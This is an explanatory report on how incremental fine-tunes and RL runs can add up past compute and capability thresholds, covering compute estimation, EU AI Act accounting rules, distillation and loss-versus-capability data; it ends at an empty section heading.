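# Reviewing incremental AI training runs and fine-tunes against capability thresholds

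## What is a capability threshold, and how can small runs add up to one?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer or a regulator sets in advance. A model that reaches it must be given new safeguards, reviewed, or halted. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks built around such thresholds, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on its member companies' practices. A model crosses a typical threshold if it can give people with only modest technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

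A capability threshold is useful only if someone tests the model at the right moment. This was fairly simple when developers trained a new model in one long run and released it once, at the end. They now build a model in many steps, each starting from what the last one produced, and release several versions along the way. Each step may be too small to trigger a review, even if the steps together take the model past the threshold.

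### How developers build a model

A language model consists of an architecture (a fixed arrangement of calculations) and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the results of those calculations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the model receives data and its parameters adapt in response.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. The result is the base model, which knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as worked mathematics or examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the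 attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits the RL stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

The developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. A later run starts from a checkpoint, so it keeps most of what the model learned in earlier runs. One checkpoint can lead to a whole family of models. For example, a coding model, a cheap chat model and next month's flagship may all come from the same base model. A sequence is a series of runs within such a family, in which each run starts from the weights that the previous run produced.

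Pretraining and fine-tuning differ by degree. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that both use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, likewise concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between phases. A developer that trained a model on general text for long enough would in effect be pretraining it again, even if it called the work fine-tuning.

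### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For most purposes a rule of thumb is enough:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

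The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example, with P in place of N. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer later fine-tuned that model on another 33 billion tokens, N would stay the same and D would be a hundredth as large, so the extra run would use a hundredth as much compute.

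The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For RL, it underestimates compute because it leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts the model learns from.

### Where a limit can apply

A compute limit applies to an input to training. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is about 130 times the compute used to train the model in the example.

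A loss limit applies to an intermediate measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. This is still only a proposal.

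A capability limit applies to the result, what the model can do. The weapons threshold in the developers' frameworks is one.

Limits closer to the harm itself take more work to check and can only be checked later. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before the run begins, because it must reserve the machines, and it can measure loss during pretraining. Capabilities can be tested only once a model is trained, and the most informative tests need people and time. In one kind, novices attempt a laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare their success. Compute and loss are easier to measure but are less reliable guides to risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect. They would therefore use compute as a first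 filter to select models for closer examination, and use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Loss also does not reflect the effects of RL, which is a further weakness. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (one score computed from many benchmarks).

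### The problem stated exactly

Suppose a rule requires a review of any training run whose compute exceeds a limit T. A developer trains a model in n successive runs, each using less than T. Because the rule applies to each run separately, none of them requires a review, even though their total compute can come close to n times T. A single run using that much compute would require a review.

In the simplest case, described by Pistillo and Villalobos, a developer has a model below the legal compute limit and wants a better one. If it trains the new model from scratch, it exceeds the limit and has to comply with the law. If it instead fine-tunes the old model with an amount of compute that is also below the limit, it may not have to comply, even though the two amounts together exceed the limit. Pistillo and Villalobos present this as a loophole that a developer might exploit on purpose, but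 a company that improves its product a little every month in good faith produces the same pattern.

Test scores can drift in the same way. Full assessments are expensive, so developers often begin with what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative assessment, which compares the new model with one that has already passed. The new model can pass if it is broadly less capable than a model that was safe enough without safeguards, which leaves no room for upward drift. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that was safe with certain safeguards and will get the same ones. This second route allows drift, because each version can be about as capable as the one before it while the tenth is much more capable than the first.

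In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a full assessment if a single run uses more than 10^25 FLOP or if a version scores at least 5 points higher on a capability index than the previous version. The developer counts the base model and its first post-training as one run, and has fully assessed version 1.

| Version | Compute of this run (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Index score | Rise on previous version |
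|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 140 | – |
| 2 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 143 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 10.2 × 10^24 | 147 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 10.8 × 10^24 | 151 | 4 |

None of the later versions triggers anything. Yet cumulative compute is over 10^25 by version 3, and version 4 is 11 points above version 1, the last fully assessed model. That is more than twice the rise that was supposed to trigger a new assessment.

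In principle, this problem doesn't affect the capability threshold itself, which depends on what the model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. A full assessment of version 4 should find a dangerous ability if there is one. The problem arises earlier, when somebody decides whether version 4 needs a full assessment.

When a model passes from one company to another, small modifications can also add up without any of the modifying companies becoming legally responsible for the model. In the EU, the company that places a model on the market is its provider and is responsible for it, and the European Commission treats all further development by that company as part of the same model's lifecycle. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training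 compute. If three companies modify the model one after another, each adding 30% of the original compute, the final model has had 1.9 times the training compute of the original, but on a plain reading of the rule none of the three has become a provider.

### Who does the reviewing

The developers' own safety teams do most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between these teams and the ones that build the models. The safety teams are also best placed to know about every run, including those that never lead to a release.

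A few outside evaluators now work inside AI developers. In 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated from inside Anthropic how much the company's models were speeding up its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own framework. Outside readers cannot fully check that judgement because the published report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will also admit embedded evaluators, in at least some form.

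Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the developers. But the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, has the power under the AI Act to require information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and request safeguards or a recall. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

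### Why the question sharpened in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 it was reasonable to think that little of this mattered for compute limits. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Models were also fine-tuned constantly, often by companies other than the original developer, so measuring the compute and repeating the tests for every version would have been a heavy burden for a small correction. They still wanted new capability tests periodically and whenever a developer released a new model family.

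That advice made sense as long as later training stayed small compared with pretraining. Developers then began using RL on a large scale, mainly to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says only that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the growing emphasis on RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) goes further, finding strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and naming reasoning models as the driver.

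Pretraining, meanwhile, changed little at OpenAI. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from loss figures OpenAI has since published that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training. A reviewer who watched only for big new pretraining runs would have had little to review for most of that period. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so a reviewer now has to follow improvements in both pretraining and post-training.

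Compute limits have also become somewhat less effective. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to figures Kaplan disclosed and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A 2023 US executive order had set 10^26 FLOP as the level at which developers had to report to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

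Releases also became more frequent, and by late 2026 new versions from the same developer were often only weeks apart. A study with human participants can easily take longer than that. A developer releasing this often cannot fully assess every version before the next one is ready, so it has to choose which versions get a full assessment. Release dates are a poor guide to that choice, because developers also use stronger models internally that they have not released.

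## How much can later training add to the same base model?

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models and their scores on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. He gave both figures for OpenAI's models too, whose losses OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The numbers below cover seven models from 2024 and 2025 and come from an account of his post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

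| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Models from the same company can be compared, however. Claude gained 10.5 points in eight months while its pretraining loss stayed the same to three decimal places. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o and 12 points above GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a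 model's capabilities but not a maximum.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public version of the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, or more than three and a half years at the slower one. The 2.9-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 deserves less weight, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o3 alone is about 3 points wide.

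The table may record repeated post-training on one frozen base model, but the companies have not published the training steps between these models. Two different base models can have the same loss, and a developer can continue pretraining on mathematics or code without much effect on the average loss over its test text. OpenAI's test set is also small, as thezvi notes, so the difference between 0.904 and 0.902 is not reliable evidence. Some of the advantage of o1 and o3 comes from computation at the time of use, because they reason at length before they answer. The table shows that large gains came without any visible improvement in pretraining, but not which run produced them or how much any single run added.

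It also doesn't show that pretraining had stopped mattering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are chat models without o1's kind of reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher.

The 2026 models also show no fixed relation between loss and capability score. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had almost the same loss as Fable 5 (0.248 against 0.250) but scored 4.7 points more. An internal Anthropic model from August scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238, while the released Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a worse loss of 0.243. At OpenAI, by contrast, loss improved faster without a matching change in scores. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The same analysis found no comparable acceleration in capability scores,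 as 机器之心 reports.

Later training may even explain why a whole company's models start improving faster. In late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects it is just the effect of large-scale reasoning RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The data are sparse and noisy, and both explanations could be partly right.

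### Large gains from small runs

The effect of a single training run is clearer when the starting model is known or can at least be guessed. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the reasoning training behind o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed GPT-4o's scores very little. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o, since OpenAI has not confirmed this.

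Studies of open models involve less guesswork. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 800 carefully chosen solutions. The table compares the resulting models with o1 and with R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is an American school mathematics competition.

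| Starting model | Later training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (probably) | Reasoning training for o1, probably under 10% of pretraining compute | GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% |
| DeepSeek's base model | 8,000 steps of RL for R1-Zero, about 20% of pretraining compute | AIME 2024 | 10% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1: 1,000 worked solutions | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
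| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO: 800 worked solutions | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 63.3% |

The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the run used at most 16 × 1,560 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Alibaba pretrained the 32.5-billion-parameter base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took 6 × (32.5 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tune therefore doubled the score using less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute.

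These results somewhat overstate the effect of training. Muennighoff and colleagues gained the last 7 points while the model was in use: when it was about to end its reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. And the two papers scored the same untouched model at 26.7% and 16.5%, so the test setup alone changed the score by about 10 points. These differences are still far too small to explain gains of 30 and 47 points.

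Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training at the frontier grew roughly tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. It expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of a leading model's training compute. Tenfold growth cannot continue for long once reasoning training takes a large share of the compute budget. But reviewers now have to consider both very small runs that have large effects and later runs that use about as much compute as pretraining.

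### Learning from a stronger model

Stronger models generated the worked solutions in s1 and most of those in LIMO, so both are cases of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". In classic distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's logits, the scores the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A looser form trains the student on text the teacher generated.

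Distillation takes little compute because the teacher can already produce good solutions. In RL, a model has to find a good solution by chance before the training algorithm can reinforce it. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the developer must run 1,000 attempts on average to get one success, and a simple grader marks each attempt only "right" or "wrong", perhaps after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A teacher's solution of the same length gives the student 10,000 tokens to imitate. The teacher's logits provide even more information, since they also show which other tokens would have been reasonable and by how much.

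*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares RL with distillation on copies of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of RL and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions from its R1 work. The RL copy scored 47% on AIME 2024 and the distilled copy 72.6%. Epoch AI cites an older example, DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and used about 3% of the compute BERT had needed. All such savings look smaller if one also counts the compute used to train and run the teacher model.

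ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The difference of about seven months is an upper limit on what distillation contributes, because followers also copy published methods, reuse training tasks and pick up ideas informally. ChinaTalk prefers to call all of these practices, including distillation, "drafting", a term from cycling.

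Distillation complicates the review of a sequence of training runs because how much the student can gain depends heavily on the teacher, which may be a stronger model that the developer has never released. A record of only the student's base model and compute could look entirely harmless.

### Narrow gains, broad gains and losses

A large gain on a mathematics competition does not imply an equally large gain in general ability. The s1 model gained 30 points on AIME 2024 but only about 11 on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, where it rose from 49% to 59.6%. Even that smaller gain may not all have carried over from mathematics, because some of the 1,000 training questions were about science.

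The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 covers a broader range of tasks, since the index combines many benchmarks. But benchmarks favour tasks with answers that a computer or an answer key can check, and RL works best on those tasks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that between the start of 2025 and October, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and from about 10% to 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These gains came largely without bigger training runs and were most striking where answers were easy to verify. Bengio and colleagues also caution that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real use.

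A narrow gain can matter more to a reviewer than a broad one. For example, fine-tuning on virology protocols might bring a model closer to a biological weapons threshold without changing its score on a general capability index.

Later training can also make a model worse. Ye and colleagues tested a version of their starting model that had been fine-tuned on 100,000 mathematics solutions from a public collection, more than a hundred times as much data as LIMO used. It scored 6.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.5% for the starting model, presumably because the solutions were short and taught it to skip its reasoning. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, the model became more helpful but did worse on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining data back in reversed most of the decline. A developer therefore cannot assume that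 a new version retains every ability of the previous one, and a drop on one test is not evidence of a drop on another.

### New abilities or latent ones?

RL may teach a base model to do things it could not do before, or it may make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, the ability was latent, meaning it was present in the base model but hard to bring out.

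In his account for OpenAI, Pachocki leans strongly towards the view that pretraining creates a model's capabilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL then elicit them. He notes that GPT-4's base model could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing), which prompted OpenAI to develop the ability into reasoning models. He also reports that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. That suggests a base model limits what later training can achieve, although OpenAI's RL surely improved over the same period.

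The best-known experimental case for latency uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.95^100), while the RL model averages only 50% because it still can't solve the second. In this example, RL makes the model far more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

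Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing of the curves in real models. Across several model families and RL algorithms, the RL-trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small and lower when k was large. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the RL models' answers. The researchers concluded that RL in which a program checks the answers stays within bounds set by the base model, whereas distillation can go beyond them by adding reasoning patterns from the teacher that the student lacked.

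With a large k, a model can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. This weakens the evidence from mathematics competitions much more than the evidence from programming problems, where Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern and where guessing won't produce a program that passes a set of tests.

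A more serious reply is that the RL runs in question may have been too short or too uniform. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, that range stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. *ProRL* is good evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but its model was tiny by commercial standards.

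In 2026 the debate turned to the order of training tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title answers Yue and colleagues in nearly their own words, argues for a curriculum, which typically moves from easier problems to harder ones. A model that never solves a hard problem has no successful attempts to learn from, but practice on easier problems may raise its success rate above zero, which gives RL successes to reinforce.

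Part of the disagreement may be about words. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about six times in a million (0.3^10), so a tester who samples 1,000 attempts will almost certainly see none succeed. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the ability to do the whole task looks new, and for any practical purpose it is. Since a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, "absent from the base model" can only mean "too rare to find with this many attempts".

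### Which model should a reviewer assess?

If later training only brings out latent abilities, a developer could test the base model once, thoroughly and with the best elicitation available, and treat the result as an upper limit on the capabilities of every model built from it. If RL creates new abilities, later models could exceed that limit, so each substantial run needs its own assessment.

The first policy is hard for testers to carry out even if Yue and colleagues are right. To find an ability that shows up once in 500 attempts, testers need an easy way to recognise success. They have one for mathematics and code but not for laboratory procedures, because nobody is going to carry out 500 procedures to see whether one works.

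A weapons threshold depends on how much the model actually helps, rather than on its latent ability. A model that gives the right protocol once in 100 answers is of little use to a novice who cannot tell which answer is right, but one that gives it 90 times in 100 may be over the threshold. RL that only makes a model reliable can therefore move it past a capability threshold. This makes the dispute less important to the reviewer than it first appears. Large RL runs need testing on either view, and the open question is how much warning a good assessment of the base model can give. Distillation is less disputed, because it is an exception even in the main evidence for latency.

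Caputo (2025) noted early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that the laws then in preparation largely assumed AI would advance through more pretraining. Reviewers of individual models could easily make the same assumption. To know the limits of GPT-4o in the spring of 2024, a reviewer would have had to anticipate the kind of training used for o1, which OpenAI did not announce until September.

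## How is the compute of successive runs added up?

To add up the compute of successive runs, a developer estimates how much each run used, then decides which runs and what other work to count. The estimates are mostly arithmetic. Regulators, researchers and industry disagree about what to count, and the choice can put the same model above or below a legal limit.

### Estimating one run

The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. One starts from the architecture and the data. For dense language models, it reduces to the 6ND rule, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens processed in training (D). Text used twice counts twice. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, which makes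 about 10 trillion tokens and roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a fraction of their theoretical peak. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and utilisation is assumed to be 50%, the run used about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

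The hardware method suits RL better because the chips' running time includes the hours spent generating attempts, which 6ND leaves out. However, chips usually run much further below their peak when generating text than when training on existing text, so a developer that assumed 50% utilisation throughout could badly overstate the compute of an RL run. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report estimates from both methods. A large gap between the two suggests that at least one is wrong.

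### Deciding what to include

When a family of models branches, the sum has to follow the branches. Suppose a developer makes a coding model and a chat model separately from the same base model. The coding model's total includes the base run and the coding run, but not the chat run. If the developer then averages the two models' weights to make a merged model, all three runs belong in the merged model's total, and the base run should count once rather than twice. For any model m,

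C(m) = Σ c(r), over every r in H(m)

where c(r) is the compute of run r, and H(m) is the set of runs and other work that count as part of the model's history. The disputes are about what goes into H(m).

The AI Act names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to count toward the 10^25 limit. The European Commission reads this as a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and lists exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) starts from a wider rule that counts all the compute a developer uses to develop the model, even on branches that the final model doesn't descend from.

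| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| RL: updating the weights | Counts | Counts |
| RL: generating the model's own attempts | Probably counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including samples thrown away | Counts |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Counts |
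| Training models that are later merged | Counts | Counts |
| Discarded runs | Does not count if only human know-how survives | Counts |
| A base model trained by another company | Counts | Counts, unless the model was free and open |

Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in a deployed model, then allowing specific exclusions. This default includes continued pretraining, RL updates, and the compute used to train weights that a developer merges into a model or obtains from another company. It excludes discarded runs, because they never update a deployed model. Synthetic data and teacher models contribute less directly, so the default alone doesn't determine whether their compute counts. They also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but avoid being counted.

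The Frontier Model Forum takes the narrowest view. As Casper and colleagues summarise its 2024 brief, the Forum would count only end-to-end training, excluding discarded branches and recomputation (calculations that chips repeat to save memory). Presumably it would also exclude synthetic data and teacher models. Casper and colleagues are critics of the Forum, which they describe as representing industry interests. They argue that its rules would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. But the Commission also excludes recomputation.

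The Commission's rule on synthetic data seems to cover RL attempts, though the Commission doesn't name them. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the 10. RL attempts, too, are private text that a model generates for training, and the failed ones help identify the good ones. A developer could argue that attempts aren't "data" in the usual sense, but it would still have to explain why they don't contribute to the model's capabilities.

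If a developer keeps training the same weights, the total keeps growing. If it instead trains fresh weights on the old model's outputs, the Commission's exemption for teacher models removes the old model's training compute from the total, leaving only the new training and the generation of private examples. The new model, or student, could therefore have much of the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model but a total of 10^25 FLOP, which would make the compute figure misleading. The exemption may still not help a provider escape its duties, because the Commission understands "model" broadly and could treat teacher and student as stages of the same one.

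Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of developing R1, the stronger reasoning model from which V3 learned. But R1 started from V3's base model, so adding the totals of the two models would count the base run twice.

Discarded runs are harder to classify than the table suggests. The Commission excludes exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. But a developer may also train ten versions of a model in parallel and release the best. The developer learns nothing in particular from the other nine, but needs them to find the best one, just as 90 rejected samples were needed to find 10 good ones. The Commission's reasoning about samples suggests counting all ten runs, although its guidelines don't address this case.

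When a developer builds on a free, open model, Casper and colleagues would leave that model's compute out of the total. Records of how much compute went into such models are often poor, and because anyone can download them, they provide a baseline for what is already available. They suggest still counting the compute if the same developer released the open model recently, for example within six months before the new project began, because otherwise a developer could publish its own base model and restart the count at zero. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights a model starts from, whoever trained them, although a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only under the separate one-third rule.

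Casper and colleagues also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. They don't want developers to skimp on safety to stay below a limit. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an auditable, itemised report, because safety work often improves a model in other ways too. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but counts all training that updates the weights, including safety training.

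The widest proposal, from a 2023 forum post, is to count every computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. That includes the base model, any models that generated some of its training data, the models used to make those, and so on. Random starting weights and text that provably existed before September 2021 need no further accounting. The post also weights operations by numerical precision, counting a 16-bit multiplication as 1.2 times an 8-bit one, whereas the Commission counts all operations equally.

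This rule would close the distillation gap, but it is nearly unworkable for anyone who trains on recent web pages. Many of those pages contain text from AI models, and nobody can work out which models wrote it or how much compute went into them. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

### Four runs and a limit of 10^26

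A hypothetical developer trains a base model and improves it three times. The limit in this example is 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's and New York's laws, but it applies to cumulative compute, counted by the Commission's method.

| Run | Type of training | Compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | Continued pretraining | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
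| 3 | RL | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning on private synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10.5 × 10^25 |

No single run reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.05 × 10^26. The total crosses the limit a little over halfway through the fourth run.

The model crosses the limit only if the compute used to generate the RL attempts is counted. Suppose the attempts in run 3 contain D tokens. Generating them takes about 2ND operations, since each token needs only a forward pass. The developer discards half the attempts, for instance because the model solved those problems every time and could learn nothing more from them. Training on the other half takes 6N × D/2 = 3ND operations, so the whole run takes about 5ND. Generation is two fifths of that, or 0.72 × 10^25 FLOP. Without it, the total across runs falls to 9.78 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the limit.

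Including a discarded run has the opposite effect. If the developer had also tried and abandoned a different RL run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, Casper and colleagues would count it too. The total would then reach 10.2 × 10^25 after run 3, so the model would be over the limit one version earlier.

The 30% margin matters even more in this example. A developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could report as little as 8.1 × 10^25, because the true figure would still be within 30% of that estimate. The possible error is larger than any of the three later runs. The Commission requires developers to use their best judgement and record their assumptions, so they can't simply pick the lowest figure in the range. But a total within a few per cent of a limit is weak evidence about which side the model is on.

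The Commission expects a provider to estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and planned compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. In this example, a developer that hadn't yet planned run 4 would have had no reason to expect to exceed the limit until it reserved the chips for that run.

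For a provider that keeps developing its own model, this largely solves the problem of small runs that each stay below the limit. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret the Act differently.

### Is compute still a useful filter?

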